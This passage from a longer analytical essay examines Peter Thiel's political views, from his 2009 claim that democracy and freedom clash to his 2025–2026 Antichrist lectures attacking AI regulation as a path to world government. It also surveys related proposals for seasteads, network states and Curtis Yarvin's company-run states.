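By 2015 Thiel had become less interested in monetary reform. In a public conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, he said he would much rather abolish most regulations and keep the Federal Reserve than keep the regulations and switch to Bitcoin or gold. He had also become more practical about creating new territory. When an audience member asked him to support privately run cities, he said the idea would be terrific if it worked, but he would want a convincing plan that cost $50 million instead of $50 billion.

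### Whether democracy and freedom are incompatible

The 2009 essay depends on what Thiel means by freedom. In a Big Think video, *Why Peter Thiel is a Libertarian*, he described his libertarianism as strong support for free markets along with fairly liberal views on most social issues. The essay's argument relies almost entirely on the free markets. On this account, a free society needs low taxes and light regulation, but majorities prefer benefits and protection. Because majorities get what they prefer in a democracy, it will not stay free.

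Thiel's evidence is mostly a record of how one country voted over about ninety years. That record could show that American voters disliked his policies, but not that no democracy can have them. A critic at Slate made a similar point more rudely, describing Thiel's grievance as the public's failure to support "unregulated, winner-take-all capitalism".

The record is also less one-sided than he suggests. American women could vote in every presidential election of the 1920s, the decade he most admires. Jason Sorens, another contributor to the Cato Unbound exchange, pointed to the rise of free trade in the nineteenth century and concluded that incentives shape governments more than ideology does. In the 1980s and 1990s, elected governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere cut taxes or sold off state industries. Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution raised this history with Thiel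 at a January 2020 meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society, an association of free-market thinkers, in an interview published as *China, Globalization, Capitalism, Silicon Valley, Political Correctness, and Exceptionalism*. Thiel's note on suffrage also complained that America imprisoned people for using mild drugs, but in 2012 voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational cannabis.

Thiel later softened the claim. He told Cowen in 2015 that he had meant democracy and capitalism "weren't quite compatible", and added that the United States was hardly a democracy because unelected agencies made most of the decisions. If he is right about the agencies, voters are not solely to blame for the growth of government. But he did not conclude that elected politicians should take over. He disliked much of what the Federal Reserve did and thought Congress would do it worse.

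The best reply on Thiel's behalf starts with someone who loses a vote. The majority may merely prefer other policies, but that is little comfort to her if those policies decide what she may earn, build or smoke. If her rights last only while most people approve of them, they are permissions. Thiel had this in mind when he wrote that politics means "interfering with other people's lives without their consent". Anyone can vote for a benefit that someone else will pay for, and no single voter suffers much of the harm if the policy turns out badly, so the problem has little to do with the tastes of women, welfare recipients or any other group.

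Milton Friedman went further in a passage that Robinson read aloud at the Mont Pelerin meeting. He believed that democracy needs a relatively free economy, but that a democratic society, "once established, destroys a free economy". If he was right, democracy slowly undermines a condition of its own survival, which gives even people who care about elections but not tax rates reason to worry.

This reply points to a real tension between majority rule and individual rights, which is why constitutions put speech and religion beyond the reach of an ordinary majority. But those limits operate inside democracies, some of which have kept both elections and largely private economies for generations, so "incompatible" is too strong. The reply also does not show that leaving is the answer, since someone who moves to a privately owned settlement and has no vote there lives there only with the owner's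 permission. When Robinson asked Thiel about Friedman's pessimism, Thiel answered that extreme optimism and extreme pessimism were equally wrong and that history never settles such things for good.

### Intelligence services, monopolies and Google

*The Straussian Moment*, which the Internet Archive's copy dates to 2007, is Thiel's response to the September 11 attacks. In it, two years before he proposed an escape from politics, he respectfully discussed a thinker who considered such an escape a delusion. The essay begins, as *The Sovereign Individual* does, by observing that technology lets very small groups do enormous damage. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected this to help break up the state, but Thiel wrote that it "inexorably demanded more security at the expense of less freedom", and he dismissed the absolute language of civil-liberties groups as an anachronism.

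The German legal scholar Carl Schmitt held that politics consists of telling friends from enemies and that nobody can opt out, because the enemy will keep fighting. In the essay, Thiel finds this persuasive as a diagnosis but fears that a West that followed Schmitt would come to resemble its attackers. He then turns to the philosopher Leo Strauss, who thought that even the most just society needs spies. Thiel observes that America's checks and balances stop any single ambitious person from rebuilding the republic, and he looks for a way around them. Instead of the United Nations and its endless debates, he writes, "we should consider Echelon", an interception network run by the United States and its English-speaking allies. He describes it as secret coordination among the world's intelligence services and calls it "the decisive path to a truly global pax Americana".

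It is hard to say how far Thiel endorses this. The essay then turns to René Girard, a French literary theorist who argued that people copy one another's desires, become rivals, and in early societies ended the fighting by uniting to kill a scapegoat. On this view, modern people know that the scapegoat was innocent, so killing one no longer restores peace, and violence may have no limit. Thiel closes by advising Christian leaders "in every close case, to side with peace". Botz-Bornstein, in *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism*, thinks Thiel left the conclusion unresolved on purpose, and notes that people have often read the essay as a framework for techno-authoritarianism. The Echelon passage supports that reading, but the ending does so only weakly. That passage is also the hardest part of the essay to reconcile with Thiel's 2009 essay, because if spies cooperate everywhere, there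 is nowhere to escape to.

Thiel's business advice raises a similar difficulty. *Zero to One* (2014), which he wrote with Blake Masters, advises founders to aim for a monopoly, meaning a company so much better than its rivals that it has no close substitute. Firms in a crowded market compete away their profits, whereas a monopoly can afford to invest in long projects. Thiel repeated to Cowen that monopoly is the goal of every successful business. A libertarian like Nozick could accept this if nobody used force or fraud, but it is less obvious that monopoly spreads power. The usual answer is that someone will invent something better and displace the monopolist, but at COSM in 2019 Thiel said that new companies were finding it harder to break through and that the big ones had grown more dominant.

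His host there, the writer George Gilder, asked about the antitrust cases against Google and Facebook. Thiel disclosed that he sat on Facebook's board. He then argued, in effect, for preferring one concentration of power to another, saying that the likeliest alternative to Silicon Valley's giants was "even more centralization", in the form of Chinese companies that answer to the Communist Party.

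By then he had also returned to electoral politics. He spoke for Donald Trump at the Republican convention in July 2016, and The Intercept's *Peter Thiel* (2016) described the speech as nostalgic for "strong, daring federal spending". He had made a similar point to Cowen the year before, saying that the government of the 1930s and 1940s had been technically competent, and that today a letter from Einstein would get lost in the White House mail room. In terms of Fukuyama's chart, he was complaining that the state had lost strength as well as that its scope was excessive.

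Thiel called on state power most clearly in 2019, over AI. In July he told a conference of nationalist conservatives that the FBI and the CIA should question Google about its "seemingly treasonous" dealings with China. On 1 August, in the *New York Times* article *Good for Google, Bad for America* (Thiel, 2019), he called AI a military technology, useful to any army for analysing intelligence and breaking into enemy networks. Google had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing in 2017. The next year, after a staff revolt, it announced that it would abandon Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon. Thiel argued that because the Chinese Communist Party required civilian researchers to share their work with the army, Google was helping a rival's military while refusing to help its own country's.

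The evidence for the accusation was thin. A few months earlier, Google had denied working with the Chinese military. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* quoted Elsa Kania, a specialist at the Center for a New American Security, who knew of no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly benefited the Chinese military. She still thought the risk was real, because some of Google's actual and potential university partners were committed to sharing research with the military. But Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft also ran research centres in China. Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* added that the newspaper had not told readers that Thiel sat on the board of Facebook, one of Google's largest competitors.

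Brian Doherty, a libertarian journalist who had taken part in the 2009 exchange with Thiel, now decided that Thiel was no longer a libertarian. In *Peter Thiel Explains the New 'National Conservatism'*, Doherty (2019) wrote that Thiel wanted to use the state as a weapon against his enemies: Google, China and the universities. This is partly unfair, because even Nozick's night-watchman state defends its people against foreign armies, and if AI is a weapon, keeping it from a hostile power could be part of that job. But Thiel's speech went well beyond defence. He proposed tariffs of 25 percent on Chinese goods as a starting point, which would tax Americans for choosing to trade with China.

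### AI, cryptography and the 2020 preface

Thiel first summed up his worry about AI in a slogan on 31 January 2018, in a debate at Stanford with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. CTOvision, a technology site, recorded a fuller version, that crypto decentralises and AI centralises. Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018) reported the shorter version, "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist." According to crypto.news' *Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman*, Hoffman largely agreed but called cryptocurrency anarchy and AI the rule of law.

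The same facts fit both sets of labels. Nobody can confiscate a bitcoin without its owner's private key, so a dissident may see liberty where someone trying to collect a court judgment sees anarchy. Thiel thought AI needs huge collections of data, which large companies and governments hold. When a guest at the Manhattan Institute's *2019 Wriston Lecture* asked him why AI was communist, he said that its main practical use was to monitor people until the system knew more about them than they knew about themselves. He thought this might let communism succeed as a way of ruling people, even if it still failed as an economic system. He also pointed out that China's rulers love AI and hate crypto. That is evidence of what they expect from each technology, but it doesn't settle whether AI must centralise power.

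He brought these ideas together in a two-page preface, dated 6 January, to the 2020 edition of Davidson and Rees-Mogg's book. Above all, he writes, Davidson and Rees-Mogg missed the rise of China, which he calls probably the biggest "megapolitical" development since 1997. The Communist Party had built its own version of the Information Age, nationalist and controlled by the state. His example is Hong Kong, which the book had presented as a model of the kind of place that would flourish. Thiel writes that China "has crushed" it. This was slightly early, since Beijing did not impose a national security law on Hong Kong until that June. Eleven days after the date of the preface, Robinson could still offer, as one plausible view, that the freedom movements in Hong Kong and Taiwan had put Beijing on the defensive.

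Thiel calls China's rise "less a refutation" of the authors than "a dramatic raising of the stakes", and says that trends such as jurisdictional competition are still at work. That reading is generous to them, given what happened to Hong Kong. It had low taxes and plenty of mobile capital, as the book recommended, but it had no army of its own and belonged to a country with one of the world's largest. If small territories thrive because large-scale force is no longer worthwhile, as the authors argued, Hong Kong should have fared differently. They had also forecast China's own decline.

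The preface then recasts the book's forecast as a contest between two technologies, which Thiel sums up as "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian." Strong cryptography could lead to a decentralised world of individuals, while AI might solve what economists call the calculation problem. A planner who has to divide steel between tractors and bridges needs to know what millions of people want and what they would give up to get it. Market prices carry that information, and Friedrich Hayek called the idea that a planning authority could ever possess it "a somewhat comic fiction". Thiel suggests that AI could in theory gather enough of it to control a whole economy from the centre. He expects the future to fall somewhere between the two extremes, and he tells readers that their actions will help decide where. The contest resembles the race he described in 2009, except that some of the technology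 now helps the state.

When Robinson asked him that same month whether AI would prove Hayek wrong, Thiel was more cautious. He thought the talk about AI was somewhat exaggerated and described a hybrid that might last "for longer than we'd like", in which farmers sell their cabbages in an open market while face-recognition software tracks people everywhere. Such a government leaves economic calculation to the market but can still find anyone it wants to arrest, so the danger Thiel saw in AI does not depend on whether a computer can plan an economy.

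## Peter Thiel on world government and AI regulation, 2025 and 2026

In 2020 Thiel worried that governments would use AI to watch everyone. By 2025 he also worried that people frightened of AI would accept a single world state they could never leave, and he came to treat many proposals for restraining AI as steps towards one.

Thiel makes this case in the language of Christian prophecy, and mostly in private. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco, each about two hours long, and in 2026 he spoke on the subject in Paris, Rome and Nashville. Outsiders know the San Francisco and Nashville talks largely from leaked recordings. He has also made the case publicly in two essays in the religious journal *First Things*, written with Sam Wolfe, and in interviews with Peter Robinson and the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat.

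### A government with no outside

Thiel's argument does not depend on religion. He accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could kill on an enormous scale. People who fear such a disaster will want a worldwide authority to prevent it, because a virus or an AI made in one country can kill people in all the others. Once that authority exists, nobody can move out of its territory, and there is no better-run neighbour to compare it with. Thiel considers such an authority a greater danger than the technologies. In the earlier example of the investor and her tax bill, she could not leave a world state, so the threat of her departure would no longer limit how much the government could tax her.

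Christians have traditionally expected the Antichrist to be a tyrant who rules the whole world shortly before it ends. In an interview for the Hoover Institution, Thiel used the word more loosely to mean a type of person who seeks to dominate the world, and suggested Nero and Napoleon as examples. He takes the Antichrist's slogan, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where people say it just before destruction overtakes them. The Christian magazine Seen & Unseen quotes him saying that the slogan resonates when "the alternative to peace and safety is Armageddon". In older stories, it was never very clear why everybody would submit to such a ruler. Thiel's answer, which he gave Douthat in June 2025, is that the Antichrist will talk constantly about existential risk and offer regulation to prevent it.

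Thiel called this century's Antichrist "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which drew on the *Washington Post*'s review of the leaked San Francisco recordings. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and two writers on the dangers of AI, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

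The katechon is the force that holds the Antichrist back. The Greek word means "the one who restrains" and comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, where Paul does not say who or what the restrainer is. Many early Christians thought he meant the Roman Empire, and Carl Schmitt revived the idea in the twentieth century. Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon* traces Thiel's interest to the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced him to Schmitt's ideas decades ago.

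In the recordings behind Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), Thiel calls the United States "the natural candidate for Katechon" and also for Antichrist. He describes it as "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it, presumably because only a power strong enough to block a world government is strong enough to build one. His fear of the state is selective. He praised the CIA of the 1960s to the 1980s as a "rogue thing outside the State Department", much as he had looked to intelligence services in his essay on Strauss as a way around constitutional checks. An unaccountable intelligence service might help to stop a world state, but it also concentrates power at home.

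Reason, a libertarian magazine, noticed that passage and still found the lectures surprisingly libertarian. It compared them with *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew in each national emergency and never shrank back to its old size. Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel and others, is even more sympathetic. His *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* treats the figure as a model of a one-world state that promises total safety. Under either reading, someone can accept Thiel's warning without the theology. Historians can also check Higgs's argument, though it concerns the growth of national governments, not whether they merge.

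### *Watchmen* and the atomic bomb

Thiel and Wolfe develop the point about fear in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in 2025. They read four works of fiction as one debate over whether science will summon the Antichrist or suppress him. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) describes an island with a powerful college of scientists. In their interpretation, its secret ruler is the Antichrist, who will conquer the world with better ships and weapons. Jonathan Swift answered Bacon in *Gulliver's Travels*, where the king of a flying island blocks out the sun to punish people who don't pay their taxes.

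Thiel and Wolfe argue that after the atomic bomb, science no longer promised safety, so a would-be world ruler could gain more by warning against it. They cite a 1946 film, *One World or None?*, which demanded worldwide control of atomic energy, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government. They also draw on Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the terrified Americans and Soviets set up a world government together. The billionaire knows, Thiel and Wolfe write, that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future".

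The last work, Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, is set eight centuries into the rule of a World Government, which orders a scientist's execution after he reveals the technology it has suppressed. Thiel and Wolfe use the story to argue that a world state would eventually stop invention, including the search for better ways to deal with danger. They rephrase the question "One World or None?" as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answer "Neither". They pray for new technologies and a "narrow, third way", but don't describe what that way would be.

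The decades after 1945 come closer than a comic book to testing whether fear of annihilation is likely to lead to world government. Few people have had better reason to fear annihilation than those who lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis. That fear produced a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but governments kept their armies, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Thiel and Wolfe concede that the Cold War put the "one world" project out of sight. They could reply that this took a hostile superpower, which is at least a reason to value having more than one superpower.

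### Tax treaties and the "illusion" of autonomy

In the leaked lectures, Thiel argued that parts of the world state already exist. He said that since 2000, governments had built an "incredible machinery of tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture". According to AFP, he complained that this machinery leaves wealthy people only an "illusion of power and autonomy".

*Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, from The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, prints his list of the parts. It includes the Patriot Act, the erosion of Swiss bank secrecy, the SWIFT network through which banks send payment instructions, and the Common Reporting Standard, an agreement to exchange information about bank accounts. He added that American citizens owe tax wherever they live. Reason reports that he linked all this to the Book of Revelation, in which nobody can buy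 or sell without the mark of the beast.

*The Sovereign Individual* forecast that wealth would escape the state. Twenty-eight years later, Thiel, one of the book's richest admirers, said, "It's become quite difficult to hide one's money." He recalled that at PayPal he had tried to build "the technology to evade these policies", and admitted that the company "got co-opted" in some ways. In 2009 he wrote that politics and technology were in a race, and he now seems to be saying that politics has been winning.

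It is weaker evidence of a world state. Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks tell their country's tax office about accounts that foreigners hold, and the tax offices exchange the information. Each country still sets its own tax rates, and the United States, as Thiel noted, has not joined. A French investor can no longer count on secrecy for an account in Zurich, but she can still move to Switzerland and pay Swiss tax.

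Tax Research UK (2025) objected that Thiel recasts public oversight as "cosmic persecution". The objection is fair when a government uses that oversight to collect a tax passed by an elected parliament. But a dictatorship could use the same financial records to find an exile's savings, and a remark about Thiel's wealth does not adequately answer that part of his complaint.

### The case for global control

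In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, set out the view Thiel attacks. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (useful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball, but they turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make without a state's resources. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. If one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, a world of eight billion would contain about 800 such people.

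Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to someone. By devastation he meant something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

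The remedy depends on the kind of danger. Bombs that people could make in their kitchens would require policing that stops nearly every attempt, and Bostrom imagined an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Better policing within countries would not solve the problem of a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever country strikes first. That would require global governance strong enough to bind states.

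Bostrom did not claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warned that surveillance and world government could themselves lead to lasting tyranny. He and Thiel therefore fear the same two outcomes but disagree about the odds. If a treaty cut the chance of human extinction from 10 percent to 4 percent but raised the chance of permanent world tyranny by one percentage point, it would be worth signing unless tyranny is more than six times as bad as extinction. If it instead cut the risk of extinction by one point and raised the risk of tyranny by six, extinction would have to be more than six times as bad as tyranny to justify signing. Thiel and Wolfe's essays don't estimate either risk, so readers can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

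Yudkowsky's proposal is narrower and more urgent than Bostrom's. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the day after Thiel's first San Francisco lecture. They argue that if anyone uses present methods to build an AI far more intelligent than people, it will kill everyone, and that a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere. So they want the major powers to agree to stop the race, monitor large collections of AI chips, and enforce the limits, with military action if necessary.

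That would give inspectors a great deal of power, and Thiel is right that it would have to reach everywhere. But it would restrict only one technology, and existing states would enforce it. In the lectures, Thiel said that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Thunberg "argue for world government to stop science", which is a poor summary of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's positions.

### The pope and the race with China

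In 2026 Thiel applied the argument to a living religious leader. That May, Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) about AI. Wagman (2026) summarizes it as calling on the world to disarm AI and regulate it in the service of humanity. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, stood beside the pope as the pope presented it.

Thiel responded on 30 June, on a panel with Francis Fukuyama at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado. *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI* (The News International, 2026) notes that nobody was recording the panel, so his words come from journalists. In *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, Walters (2026) reported for CNN that Thiel accused the pope of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent". According to Asia Times, he argued that regulation could make the United States lose the AI race.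 He repeated the charge in September, saying, "The Communist Party of China is not going to listen to the pope" (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo's call to regulate AI helps China*).

The complaint that AI rules would give China the lead conflicts with the fear that they would create a world government. The rules would give China the lead only if it ignored them, and in that case they could not create a world state. Thiel can still hold both views by arguing that weak rules help China and strong ones help the Antichrist. But that leaves out a treaty that the United States and China both join, check each other's compliance with and remain free to quit, like the one the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 to scrap their medium-range missiles. In July 2025 China proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and negotiators could find out whether this was mainly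 a bid for influence.

At Aspen, Thiel also defended a strong presidency against a "tyrannical government of lawyers" and called the European Union "a bad AI", according to CNN Chile's *Peter Thiel acusa al Papa León XIV*. Lawyers and courts help keep power from becoming concentrated in the presidency, so his preference for a strong president is odd for someone whose great fear is unchecked rule.

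Recordings of the Nashville lectures reached Politico in the autumn. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel accused Obama and Pope Leo of using AI's unpopularity to boost their own popularity. He also said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had "brainwashed" many people who work on AI. Thiel opposed restrictions on AI developers that some of the most prominent ones were by then asking for. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed him.

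### Benedict XVI and Solovyov's story

The second essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in July 2026, after the Rome lectures. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI, born Joseph Ratzinger, believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at it until he retired. They point to his early book on St Bonaventure's theology of history, and to a 1988 lecture in New York that he opened with the Antichrist of the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. In a 2015 letter to a Slovak politician, Benedict wrote that "the power of the Antichrist is expanding".

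In Solovyov's 1900 story, the Antichrist is a humanitarian who wins over the world with a bestselling book on universal peace. Thiel and Wolfe think Benedict saw something similar in his former colleague Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted all religions to agree on a "World Ethos" as a basis for peace between nations.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, read the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator. This reading goes beyond the text, which mentions AI once, in a list of dangers that young people fear, and never discusses regulating it. The connection to AI regulation comes from Thiel's lectures and his remarks about Leo.

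Critics disagree about how well the essay interprets Benedict. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Benedict's interest in the subject is easy to document. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands Benedict and uses him to support a Catholicism allied with the Trump administration.

Benedict's own encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* (2009) is the best evidence against using him as an opponent of global governance. In it he wrote of an "urgent need of a true world political authority", restrained by law and leaving decisions to lower levels where possible. Thiel and Wolfe quote an earlier encyclical but pass over this one. In the late remarks they quote, Benedict discusses the pressure on Christians to accept an anti-Christian creed and doesn't retract what he had written about international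 institutions. This weakens a reply they might make, that he spoke freely only after he resigned.

Thiel and Wolfe have a stronger case with Solovyov, whose Antichrist does become ruler of a united world. As Lichtenberg retells the ending, the Antichrist offers each Christian church what it has always wanted, and most of the believers accept. Then the Orthodox leader, Elder John, exposes him by asking what he personally believes about Christ, which he cannot answer. But a test of personal faith would not help anyone judge a safety standard for AI models.

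Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* makes a theological objection, arguing that the idea of a katechon contradicts René Girard, the thinker who influenced Thiel most. Girard spent his career exposing how religion excuses violence, so his work is a strange basis for blessing a violent power as the world's protector. Father Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on AI, was harsher about the Rome lectures. According to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026), he compared the plan to a "theological regime change".

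### Rules short of a world state

The most common objection outside the churches is that the theory suits Thiel's investments. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, including those who want Palantir to explain its surveillance software. Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, applies the description to Thiel himself, citing his extreme wealth, political influence and technology that helps the state watch its citizens. Douthat had already suggested to Thiel in person that an Antichrist might find Palantir's tools useful, and Thiel replied that he didn't think that was what he was doing.

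The charge of inconsistency is a stronger objection to Thiel's argument than the charge of self-interest, because an argument can be sound even if it benefits the person making it. Someone who fears an inescapable state should worry about the technology that would let it find people, whoever sells it. Thiel partly conceded this in the leaked lectures when he said that companies like PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted".

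Lichtenberg also objects that the theory prevents debate, because nobody can discuss a rule in good faith with a person they consider a servant of the Antichrist. Thiel's defenders could answer that he thinks these people are naive, and that warning where a policy may lead is normal in politics. This defense would be more convincing if he said which policies are safe. Reason admired his refusal to give a "systematic formula", which it took as respect for his listeners' free will. But without one, a legislator has no way to tell a sensible testing requirement from the first step towards tyranny.

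If, as Thiel's premises suggest, the danger of a world state is that nobody can leave it or compete with it, then a rule is safer when people can get out of its reach and a single country can repeal it. A national AI agency easily meets both conditions, because Congress could abolish it and a company that disliked its decisions could move abroad.

Thiel's answer, given to Douthat, is that some national agencies already govern the world in practice. Other countries defer to the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors, so an inventor rejected by US regulators may have no other country to turn to. This is partly true, but governments can stop deferring when they want to. Britain approved the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine nine days before the FDA did in December 2020, and China and Russia build reactors to their own designs. The argument is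 stronger for AI, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and American export rules can apply to laboratories in countries that had no say in making those rules.

Even so, Thiel's account of how a world state would arise gives him a reason to want some rules on AI. If fear drives people to accept a world state, an actual AI disaster would do far more to bring one about than Yudkowsky's warnings. A national agency that prevented the disaster would therefore help hold off a world state, which is the katechon's role.

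## Plans for private cities, network states and company-run government

Thiel's worst case is a single world government that no one can leave. Writers close to him have been planning the opposite, a world of hundreds or thousands of small governments that compete for residents. They disagree about how those governments should work, and one of their designs would give a ruler more power over residents than any democracy allows. For each design, they have to decide who makes the rules, who enforces them, how residents can leave and who can remove the ruler.

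### Settlements at sea

Patri Friedman, a grandson of Milton Friedman, explained his plan in Cato Unbound's *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), the essay Thiel was answering when he gave up on voters. Friedman thinks libertarians campaign out of a Stone Age instinct. He argues that anyone in a small tribe who disliked how the hunters shared the meat could persuade the others to change it, but that the same effort fails in a country of millions, especially when, by the estimate he cites, at most 16 percent of people hold libertarian views.

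He prefers to treat government as an industry, one he thinks badly lacks competition. States already claim all the land, so starting a new government means winning a war, an election or a revolution. Customers rarely switch because moving abroad is so hard. He argues that more competition would help even if nobody knew in advance which laws were best, because people could try many and copy the ones that worked.

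Friedman proposed putting the new competing governments on the ocean. A floating platform is expensive, but cheaper than a revolution, and a family that disliked its government could detach its house and tow it to a different one. This would lower C, the cost of leaving in the earlier model of the investor's taxes. He left each seastead to choose its own lawmakers and police, and its own way of removing them.

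Friedman had less faith in cyberspace than May did. However sophisticated an avatar is, he wrote, "a knife between its master's shoulderblades will seriously cramp its style." A navy could also attack a seastead. Friedman considered interference by states one of the two greatest risks, along with the cost and danger of the sea. He rejected arming seasteads with weapons of mass destruction, partly because having to fight off the strongest states would make it even harder to start a country. The law professor Ilya Somin warned that governments could use an international treaty to justify suppressing a libertarian state on the high seas.

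Those who worried about seasteading have been right so far. The Seasteading Institute, which Friedman co-founded in 2008 with Thiel's money, signed a memorandum with French Polynesia in January 2017 for a floating settlement in a lagoon. Local people protested, and the government dropped the plan in 2018. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his partner Supranee Thepdet moved into a floating cabin that, by the builders' account, stood just outside Thailand's territorial waters. Thai officials accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty, and the navy towed the cabin away that April. In October 2020 a group of seasteaders bought a cruise ship, renamed it *Satoshi* after Bitcoin's inventor and planned to moor it off Panama. They couldn't get insurance and gave up within months.

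None of these projects lasted long enough to test a law. Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, had objected that building new cities inside existing countries is a catch-22, because it needs the consent of governments that have no reason to give it until they face more competition. The lagoon project also needed a government's consent.

### Online communities that buy land

Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, would start with the people and get the land afterwards. In *The Network State*, published in 2022, he lists seven steps:

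1. A founder starts an online community that hopes to become something greater.
2. The members organise so that they can act together, as a union does.
3. They meet in person, at growing scale, and build an internal economy on cryptocurrency.
4. They pool money to buy apartments, houses and eventually towns.
5. They link these places into an "archipelago" and admit people who hold a digital passport.
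6. They publish a census of their population, income and property that anyone can audit.
7. They negotiate recognition from at least one existing government, then gradually more sovereignty.

*The Network State*'s formal definition includes a "recognized founder" but no election. The founder's legitimacy comes from people choosing to follow. Srinivasan limits the government with a "social smart contract", a program that carries out an agreement automatically. Such a program can release a deposit or lock a digital door, but it can't stop an assault. Until the seventh step, the host country's police are responsible for stopping assaults and for protecting members from the founder. Disappointed members can quit, but they may have to sell their share of the building first.

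Srinivasan cites Bitcoin, which he calls "a bona fide national currency", as evidence that existing states will recognise network states. El Salvador made Bitcoin legal tender in 2021, but in January 2025 its legislature ended the obligation to accept it, under a loan deal with the International Monetary Fund. A small state that recognises a new country could come under similar pressure.

Praxis, which Dryden Brown and Charlie Callinan founded in 2019, is the best-known attempt at something like a network state. It raised $15 million in 2022 and announced up to $525 million more in October 2024, most of it conditional on progress. Brown also went to Greenland that year to look into acquiring land. At that point Praxis had thousands of online members but had not built a city.

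### The state as a company

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who blogged as Mencius Moldbug, believes that nobody can divide or limit sovereign power, a premise most libertarians reject. If a court can overrule a president, for example, then the court is the real sovereign. On this view, constitutional checks only scatter power among judges, officials, professors and journalists, who answer to nobody and gain influence as government grows. He therefore blames big government on rulers having too little power.

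In 2007 Yarvin began to set out his remedy, neocameralism, named after the cameralist administrators of Frederick the Great's Prussia. He defines a state as "a business which owns a country". Its shares trade on a market, shareholders elect a board, and the board hires a chief executive with complete authority. In *Patchwork* (2008) he imagined tens of thousands of these small states. Residents would have no vote, but anyone who disliked the management could move. Using Hirschman's terms, he called the design all "exit" and no "voice".

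May wanted a state that couldn't see its citizens, whereas Yarvin's model city has cameras everywhere, iris scans for every resident and cars that report who is riding in them. Yarvin's state would be as strong as possible on Fukuyama's chart, and its scope would be whatever turned out to be profitable. Unlike Yarvin, who thinks he knows the best form of government in advance, Friedman doesn't think anyone does, but he wants variety and could accept one such city among many.

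A chief executive who commands the army might ignore the shareholders. Yarvin proposes cryptographic locks that would let the shareholders' representatives disable the army's weapons. This would work only if rebels could neither find ordinary rifles nor force a keyholder to give up the code.

Yarvin also noticed that a state run for profit has no use for residents who cost more than they bring in. In *Patchwork* he joked about turning them into biodiesel, took it back, and suggested sealing them in cells with virtual reality. Some of this is provocation, but the problem is real, because if people are protected only by their value as customers, those without that value have no protection.

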